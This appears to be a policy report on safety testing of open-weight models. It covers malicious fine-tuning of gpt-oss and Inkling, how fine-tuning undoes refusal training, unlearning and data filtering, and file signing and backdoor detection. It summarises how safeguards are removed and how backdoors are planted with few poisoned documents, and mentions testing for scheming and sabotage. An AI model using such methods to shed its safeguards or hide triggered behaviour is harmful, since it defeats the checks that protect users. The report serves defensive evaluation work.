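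| Model size | Accuracy | Product at 5% compliance | Product at 95% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 |

A reviewer who tested only the released versions would find the two models almost equally safe, but without safeguards the larger one is clearly more dangerous. The table probably understates the difference, because each question has four options and random guessing would score about 25%. After a correction for guessing, the accuracies become 40% and 80%, so the larger model's score is twice the smaller one's instead of about one and a half times.

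Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern, but two older model families aren't enough to establish a general rule. The product is also a rough proxy, and would overestimate the danger if models handled dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. The gap might be smaller for models with protections designed to survive fine-tuning.

Removing safeguards can also damage a model. An AI judge usually rated fine-tuned versions' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 points lower than the original's, although their multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same. Another removal technique did not cause this damage. A clumsy tester could therefore produce a model that complies with every request but is less helpful than a skilled misuser's version would be.

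### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

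The team imagined a misuser with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This person could do a lot of further training but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. To simulate this person, the team used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score.

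The team first used anti-refusal training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero and preserved the model's score on a general science benchmark. The team then used domain training to try to make the model as capable as possible in either biology or hacking. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was far from the danger level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

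OpenAI calls that level "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below it too. To estimate marginal risk, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

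### The biology results

The biology version learned to use a web browser and trained on specialist data. This data included laboratory protocols with planted errors, because the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding such errors. Several of the expert scores below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
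|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | About equal to all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on and obscure knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus answer) | Between the two | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
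| Errors in unpublished protocols (52 questions) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Significantly better than all three |

The results on the written questions show why the test was necessary. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use the browser.

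The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test and did worse than o3 on the other three. In the model card, o3 also leads on the multiple-choice test. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the discrepancy.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual testing, found it less reliable and weaker in depth than o3.

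OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models, and on its own biology tests it did not give them browsers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what someone could do by misusing those models. The underestimate makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. But the study can't show how dangerous a fine-tuned Kimi K2 would be.

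Timing also affected the comparison. When OpenAI began, DeepSeek R1 was the main open competitor, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and in follow-up tests OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished before those releases, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance over open models. Because small advances can add up, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as risk relative to existing models.

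### The hacking results

To test hacking ability, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 security puzzles and then gave it new, harder puzzles at a professional level. Its score rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The new score was three points below o3's, according to the model card's figures. The team also tested models on five simulated networks, and no model, including o3, completed any of them unaided.

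Anti-refusal training could not help with these tasks because the original model had never refused them. The browser hardly helped either. The model did not try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%.

A real attacker can keep trying, so Wallace and colleagues estimated how the success rate would grow with the number of attempts, k:

success rate after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

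Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α accounts for repeated attempts failing in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If p is 10% and α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, compared with almost 100% if α were 1.

They fitted this curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live network would risk being noticed long before then.

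The team tried other ways to improve the score, such as training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four points. Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses, including wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

### Outside reviewers and the release decision

OpenAI showed an early draft and unpublished details of the training data to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. For instance, it added training data on protocol errors and created the test based on unpublished protocols. It declined to apply stronger "scaffolding" (software that helps a model use tools and choose among attempts) to every evaluation because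 it expected little further gain.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of its six urgent ones. The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only proposals it could implement within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account of the review. METR says this requirement did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

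METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High capability. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain its reasoning. This matters because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test on errors in published protocols, so that test seemed especially important in deciding whether a model was High.

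A score near 50% on 108 questions has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way, and a score near 36% on the 52 unpublished protocols has a margin of about 13 points. The expert baseline is also uncertain, because OpenAI's model card describes 54% as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as their 80th percentile. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't judge whether gpt-oss was well below High or only just below it.

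OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability in either biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered, but did not substantially advance it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss's weights, though it kept the fine-tuned versions private.

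### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines used a similar approach in 2026 and credits OpenAI with the framework. It published Inkling but held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing that model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling's main selling point is that customers can fine-tune it, so modifying the model is normal use as well as a possible route to misuse.

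Thinking Machines ran internal tests in three areas. The tests on weapons and hacking measured what the models knew and whether they could apply it. The second set covered a broad range of misuse, including by agents with tools. The third covered harmful content in text, images and audio across 17 languages, and included harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The company reports that both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

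Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release:

| Tester | Area |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Weapons and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Loss of control, including scheming and sabotage |

Thinking Machines summarises all four in one sentence, reporting that the testers either found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models or, "where relevant", found Inkling's safeguards not meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards. The company does not say which testers reached which finding. For an open model, the finding about capabilities is much more reassuring than the one about safeguards.

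The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond those models.

That may well be right, since the company did not claim that Inkling was among the most capable models. But its account of the assessment leaves out the scores, the names of the open models used for comparison, the budget, the training data and the amount of fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' model card, *Inkling-NVFP4*, lists five open models in its general benchmarks, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, but the safety tests may have used different ones. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) called the card much shorter than usual for an American AI laboratory.

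Thinking Machines' fine-tuning, as the company describes it, also covered only part of what OpenAI did. The company says it trained the models to comply, but doesn't mention extra training in biology or hacking. It may have missed little, since extra hacking training made little difference for gpt-oss, but it can't know that from a result on a different and much smaller model. It is also unclear whether FAR.AI received the compliant versions, as SecureBio did with gpt-oss.

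### How rarely developers do this

Two published examples are few, given how many open models developers release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing evaluations suit closed models and do not account for risks specific to open ones. They proposed four practices for open models and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none. Inkling came out too late to be included.

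Dombrowski and colleagues had found much the same in 2025. Meta said it had assessed Llama for weapons risks but did not report its methods or results. Alibaba published a brief safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5, apparently without trying to remove the safeguards, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. A company may test more than it discloses, but a government reviewer can't rely on undisclosed tests.

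Developers also have no standard test to follow. Casper and colleagues warn that without one, developers may miss dangerous capabilities or be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on an easy test.

### What one team with one budget can miss

Worst-case fine-tuning measures only how much dangerous capability one team got from the weights with its own data, tools and money before a deadline. The true worst case is the most that anyone will ever get from them. As with tests of the released model, finding a dangerous capability is therefore more conclusive than failing to find one.

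OpenAI's result deserves some weight because its team was probably far more capable than most misusers and it assumed a generous, seven-figure budget for fine-tuning. Few criminal groups could match both the expertise and the money. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so the fine-tuning budget is roughly as large as the computing bill for the original run.

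Even so, Wallace and colleagues list several ways their work may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools. They also did not retrain it on the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data, though someone else might.

Other techniques might work better than the ones the testers chose. Casper and colleagues note that people can also merge, compress or remove parts of models, and that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning. Even with fine-tuning, the results can depend heavily on the data and settings, and testing every combination would cost too much.

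OpenAI's study also did not cover misuse made possible by well-funded users with no bad intentions. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own research and then publishes the new weights. A misuser could download the improved model without needing the start-up's money or skill.

The number of teams trying also matters. If each team had a 5% chance of pushing a model past the danger threshold, a single evaluation would miss the danger 95% of the time. With 100 independent teams, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, and that team could share its version with everyone else. Real teams copy each other's methods, so the true figure would be lower, but one evaluator's failure is still weak evidence about what a large community will achieve.

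Techniques also improve after release. Wallace and colleagues saw gpt-oss give up too early and treated this as a limit on its general ability. But fifteen months later, Kang, Gwon and Park showed with other open models that better software can sometimes make a model keep trying.

An old result matters less as newer models appear, because a model's marginal risk depends on what else is available. Someone who wanted a hacking model in late 2026 would hardly start with gpt-oss when they could use GLM-5.3. An evaluation therefore mainly has to hold until other open models catch up. That may take months for a model far ahead of the other open ones, so reviewers should want a wider safety margin for it.

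### Choices to fix before the test

A reviewer who commissions worst-case fine-tuning has to decide in advance what sort of misuser the evaluators will imitate and when they will stop. The two published studies disclose very different amounts about these choices:

| Choice | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Misuser with a seven-figure computing budget; actual cost not given | Not published |
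| Skill | OpenAI's best internal training methods | Not published |
| Domains | Biology and hacking | Weapons and hacking |
| Training | Compliance, then specialist skills | Compliance |
| Stopping rule | For hacking, progress on a separate set of puzzles | Not published |

The budget should cover computing, data and staff time. Results at several spending levels are more useful than one, because a dangerous result that costs $1,000 calls for a different response from one that costs $5 million. Hardware can be an obstacle for a government. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight H100 chips, on which their toolkit could not remove safeguards from the 405-billion-parameter Llama without separate work. Those chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, less than half the size of Kimi K3. Time can be even scarcer than hardware, as it was for AISI and CAISI with Kimi K3.

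The level of skill used in the test should match the threat being assessed. Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have, so their result probably overstates what a novice could do alone. It may still understate what a state-backed group could do.

The result covers only the domains the companies tested. The EU's Code of Practice names four dangers, and neither company reported testing its fine-tuned models for two of them, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Apollo Research examined Inkling for loss of control, but a model that behaves well as released may behave differently after someone retrains it.

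Evaluators can keep training the model until it stops improving on a set of tasks used in neither the training nor the final test. OpenAI used the Cybench puzzles as this separate set. If evaluators stop while scores are still rising, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Signs of a weak test

A report that omits the refusal rate after fine-tuning is a warning sign. If the model still refuses some requests, a low score may reflect leftover safeguards instead of a lack of ability. OpenAI separated these two explanations at METR's request. A report should also show that the fine-tuned model still does well on ordinary tasks, preferably ones with written answers, because the damage that Dombrowski and colleagues found did not show up in multiple-choice scores.

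Even after good fine-tuning, too little effort in testing can understate what a model can do. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point tested 27 models in 2026, including two with their guardrails removed, but asked each question once and allowed no follow-up. It rightly describes all its figures as lower bounds, since a real user would rephrase the question or ask for more detail.

Tests on which every model scores zero are also of limited use. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack unaided on OpenAI's simulated networks, and partial credit, as in ExploitBench, would have helped show which model was closer. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it can look up the answers. OpenAI blocked websites with solutions to its puzzles, and a high score from a model with unrestricted internet access is suspect.

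Developers should also record what result would stop a release before the evaluators see any scores. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. If new tests require revisions, it suggests that developers share the updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

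## Testing whether built-in protections survive modification

Worst-case fine-tuning measures how dangerous a modified model can become. A developer may argue that its model is safe to publish anyway because the protection is in the weights, so every copy includes it. To check this, a reviewer has to measure tamper resistance, which is how much effort it takes to undo a model-level safeguard by changing the weights. Tamper resistance depends largely on whether the model learned the dangerous material before the developer tried to suppress it, or never learned it.

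### Refusal, unlearning and filtering

A model that refuses dangerous requests usually retains the knowledge needed to answer them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, describes the argument that safety training adds a behavioural "wrapper" without removing the underlying abilities. This would explain why OpenAI could cut gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero without lowering its general science score.

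Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself after the main training. One common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on a dangerous topic while trying to preserve it on everything else. *Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. A model could hardly relearn a scientific field from so few examples, so the knowledge was probably still there.

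The third approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who wants the missing ability has to teach it to the model. But the developer has to choose the filter before the most expensive stage of training. Casper and colleagues warn that a bad filter may become apparent only at the end of a long run, and that fixing it could mean training the model again from scratch.

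### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mostly from EleutherAI or UK AISI, tested data filtering by training several language models from scratch, some on the full data and others on filtered versions. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The models otherwise had the same design, so the team could attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filter.

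The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to weapons. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a small AI classifier selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of documents from the main training data and 9% from a shorter final stage.

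To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four options would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering caused no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

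The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps, each adjusting the weights once. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods applied after initial training.

The team also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles internal activity much as RMU does, quickly regained their biology knowledge, while the filtered models did not. The articles hadn't taught the models this biology, so circuit breaking must have suppressed the knowledge without removing it. A reviewer can repeat this test without handling any hazardous data.

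O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and weaker than other open models of similar size. They stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original biology questions. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone through months of laboratory work.

### When the missing information is in the prompt

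Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the information missing from the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and put each paper's abstract, which contained the answer, in the prompt. The filtered models had not learned the biology in training, but they answered well by reading the abstracts.

Circuit breaking did better here, because it disrupts a model's handling of the topic even when the model is given the answer. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But when the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

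This matters because many people now run models with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the dangerous information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. Their argument is persuasive for a single fact but less so for a task that requires finding and combining dozens of papers. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still hinder a model with a search tool, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

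### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, reusing filters from GPT-4o and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. The result was much less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict.

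This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a lot from half of a large dataset. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant text and, if anything, removed too much. Their comparison also better isolated the effect of filtering, since o4-mini and gpt-oss differ in more than their biology data.

A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is almost useless to a reviewer unless the developer also reports how much it removed and how this affected the finished model. Casper and colleagues found that developers often leave out this information, which makes it hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

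### Evidence from 2026 on larger and smaller models

The main follow-up studies in 2026 used smaller models than O'Brien's, so they do not settle whether strict filtering would work on a leading open model. However, several trained models in a range of sizes, and their results show a trend across those sizes.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show real dangerous abilities. They compared removing whole training documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. When only the words and phrases were removed, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about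 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This is encouraging, but Inkling has 975 billion parameters, almost 200 times as many as the largest of these models.

A filter that works better in larger models may not be harder to undo. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining to recover, as a share of their original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at UK AISI, found the opposite on one of their main tests in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting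 viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on others. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

### How much retraining it takes

Retraining in these studies is easier to compare as a share of each model's original training. The shares below are calculated from the studies' figures, and the protein model's token count is estimated from its reported compute.

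| Protection | Model | Retraining | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out weapons-related biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens, where the test ended | 0.06% |
| Filtering out viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion, protein model | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 0.25% to 0.42% |
| Filtering out medicine | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
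| The same filter, followed by RMU | 1 billion | 0.15 million tokens | 0.0007% |
| The same filter, with suppression during training | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% |

The last three rows come from Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*. Their method filters the training data, then uses some of the removed documents at regular intervals during training to make the model less likely to predict medical text. They report that undoing this takes more than 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing the filter alone. This is an improvement, but the 2.09 million tokens required are only about as much text as fifteen novels.

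As a share of original training, O'Brien's filter withstood more than 100 times as much retraining as Glarou and Jaggi's medicine filter, but the two teams defined recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model may learn how medical papers are written well before it learns much medicine. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differed.

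The choice of measure can change which protection looks best. On predicting medical papers, undoing Glarou and Jaggi's method took about nine times as much fine-tuning as undoing the removal of medical words and phrases. When they continued the fine-tuning and tested the models on medical questions instead, the two methods were about equal.

Even O'Brien and colleagues' result is modest in monetary terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. They treat 305 million tokens as enough for recovery, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount the models resisted, though they concede that it is not very much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost, so a hundredfold increase in steps may add very little difficulty.

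They expect the data to be the larger obstacle. The creators of the biology questions and documents used in the study reported spending more than $200,000 on the wider project, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. This argument is weaker for the viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues removed, which came from a public database. The protection from filtering depends heavily on how hard it is to obtain the data the developer left out.

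### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best against precise knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data, such as how a particular virus behaves. It seems to work badly against general tendencies. When earlier researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data.

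Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either group. Some of it is specialised knowledge, but much of it is reading code, finding mistakes and trying again after a failure, which a model also learns to do when it is trained to program. Most of that skill would remain if developers removed articles about famous attacks from the training data, and removing enough code to weaken it would ruin the model for programmers, who are among the developers' most valuable customers. Clare and colleagues use coding as an example of how a safety measure can conflict with a developer's commercial interests.

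In biology and medicine too, filtering out one subject somewhat weakens a model in neighbouring ones. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine, their largest model's performance fell about a third as much on biology questions as on medical ones, and almost not at all on other subjects. A developer might accept that loss in biology but would be much less likely to accept it in programming.

Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity in their experiments. They put each sensitive subject in a separate part of the model, which the developer can remove after training. A developer could publish the model without its cybersecurity part and give the full version to trusted defenders. But the cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and the main measure was how well the model predicted such text. A model that predicts security papers badly may still be able to break into a network. The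 retraining test also used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that more retraining would partly restore the missing abilities.

Attackers can also often supply the missing information. When Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3 public security fixes for Firefox, the fixes pointed to the flaws. A model with no knowledge of past attacks could still use such a fix if it understood the code.

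Moonshot's reported removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro deserves particular scrutiny because the company made that model by fine-tuning Kimi K3, which had already completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network. If Moonshot removed the data only from the later training, it may have limited what the new model gained, but it couldn't have erased the hacking ability Kimi K3 already had. A reviewer would want to compare the two models' hacking scores and then measure how much fine-tuning it takes to close any gap.

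### Why developers' own tests mislead

Developers of protections applied after training often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, the best of these protections last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

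*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and described it as the first to withstand the attacks its developers considered. O'Brien and colleagues later left TAR out of their comparison, partly because other researchers had found that it held up poorly under fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

Developers can honestly overestimate how well their protections work. TAR and similar methods train a model against simulated attacks, and the model may learn to resist only those attacks. The success of a fine-tuning attack also depends on many settings, and badly chosen ones will make almost any protection look strong. A developer has little reason to keep looking for settings that break its own method.

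Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched for those settings systematically. They subjected 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences such as TAR, to nine kinds of tampering, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. Each model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Every model scored above 0.74 after its worst attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

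Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Some models that lost more than this complied with harmful requests but were probably too damaged to give useful help. Careless testing can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it. The study covered refusals and did not test filtered models, so it does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

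Some attacks require no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple, well-known methods raised the attack success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences' designers had concentrated on stopping people from retraining the models to behave harmfully, but the models already contained enough knowledge to do harm.

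### What a reviewer should require

The testers should be independent of the developer and free to choose their own attacks. They should know how the protection works, since a skilled attacker may work it out or read the developer's paper. If the developer has already tested the protection, the testers should start with the attacks the developer didn't try.

Evaluators should try several kinds of modification, including harmless fine-tuning, deliberate fine-tuning on the protected subject, and direct interference with the model's internal activity. They should also supply the missing information in the prompt, both with and without fine-tuning, because the two together defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. They should test less-studied changes too, such as merging or compressing models. The most successful attack should count for more than the average, because a misuser can choose which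 attack to use.

The report should state the testers' budget and how many settings they tried, because a finding that the protection survived means little if they spent only an afternoon trying to remove it. It should list the cost of data separately, since that may far exceed the cost of computing.

Results should show how much effort it took to restore the dangerous ability, instead of a pass or a fail, because a protection that holds for 1,000 steps of fine-tuning could fail at 1,100. In a hypothetical test, $100 of fine-tuning might restore a fifth of the ability an unprotected model would have, and $20,000 might restore nine-tenths. A reviewer could compare those amounts with the resources of a lone amateur or an organised group. If the protection outlasts the whole budget, the report should say that undoing it takes more than that amount, not that nobody can undo it.

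Measuring recovery this way requires an unprotected version of the model for comparison. For refusal training or unlearning, the developer can supply the model as it was before that step. For data filtering, the developer would have to train a second model on unfiltered data, which is prohibitively expensive for a frontier model. A reasonable substitute is to train two much smaller models, one on the filtered data and one on the full data, though the result may not carry over exactly to the large model.

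The reviewer should also check whether another open model already has the ability that the developer removed. A filter that costs $50,000 to undo provides little protection if a malicious user can download an equally capable model that was never filtered.

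## Checking the files, the code and the model's origin

An open model can also harm the people who download it. Someone may have swapped the files, hidden malicious software in them, or trained the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Casper and colleagues think open models are more vulnerable to such tampering than closed ones, because they often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, and a single dishonest participant can add a harmful behaviour.

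### Whether the files are the ones the reviewer tested

A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, so an agency can publish the checksums of the files it tested, and anyone can compare them with the checksums of their own copies. A match shows that the files are the same, but not who made them. An attacker who controls a download page can post tampered weights with a checksum that matches them.

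A digital signature ties the files to an identity. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any size and format. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the developer signs the model and the user's software checks the signature against the identity the user expects.

A valid signature shows who signed a model, so users need to know which signer to expect. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers altered an open model to state a falsehood and uploaded it under a name one letter different from the original developer's. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, because a tampered model either fails the signature check or can be traced to whoever signed it. But someone who misreads the name could still accept a valid signature from the impostor.

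Signatures also do not cover the training data or the model's output, as Sharif notes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. A business that rents an open model from a hosting company can't use a signature to confirm that the answers it receives come from the signed files.

Developers also publish the same model in several versions. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that one. The uncompressed version's files have different checksums, and CAISI's results may not apply exactly to that version.

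### Whether the files or the software can attack the computer

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with the code that runs them. An attacker can put malicious code in the model files, so that loading the model gives the attacker control of the machine. Python's pickle format allows this because its files can contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens them, whereas the newer safetensors format stores only numbers and descriptions of those numbers.

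The software that runs a model also usually relies on packages written by other people, and an attacker may have compromised any of them. Microsoft recommends ordinary security practice and malware scanning as the first defence. Reviewers can read the source code, check where each package came from, and first load the model on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network connection. Google also points to SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built.

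Publishing the code lets outsiders look for these problems directly. But software that passes every check can still run a model whose weights make it prone to harmful behavior.

### Why inspectors cannot read a backdoor in the weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. For example, a coding assistant might normally write secure programs but insert a flaw that an attacker can exploit when a request contains a particular phrase.

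If a programmer hid such a rule in ordinary software, another programmer could find the line that checks for the phrase and see what happens next. In a language model, the rule is spread across many weights that also help with other tasks, so there is no single line to find. An inspector who has the weights can watch the model's internal activity, compare the model with an earlier version and run unlimited tests without the developer's knowledge, but none of these methods lets the inspector read the rule.

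*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Patterns in the models' internal activity distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those patterns did not necessarily control the switch. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found traces of triggers in certain layers of small models, but one backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight examined in those layers was reset to its original value.

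Khilar summarises proofs by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and others that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will detect. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. If a model instead learned the backdoor from poisoned training data, other theoretical work suggests that inspectors could in principle recover it.

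### Planting a backdoor with harmless-looking data

An attacker can create a backdoor with little poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data was also used in training. The paper's own experiments show that adding clean data can even create a backdoor that the poisoned data could not create alone.

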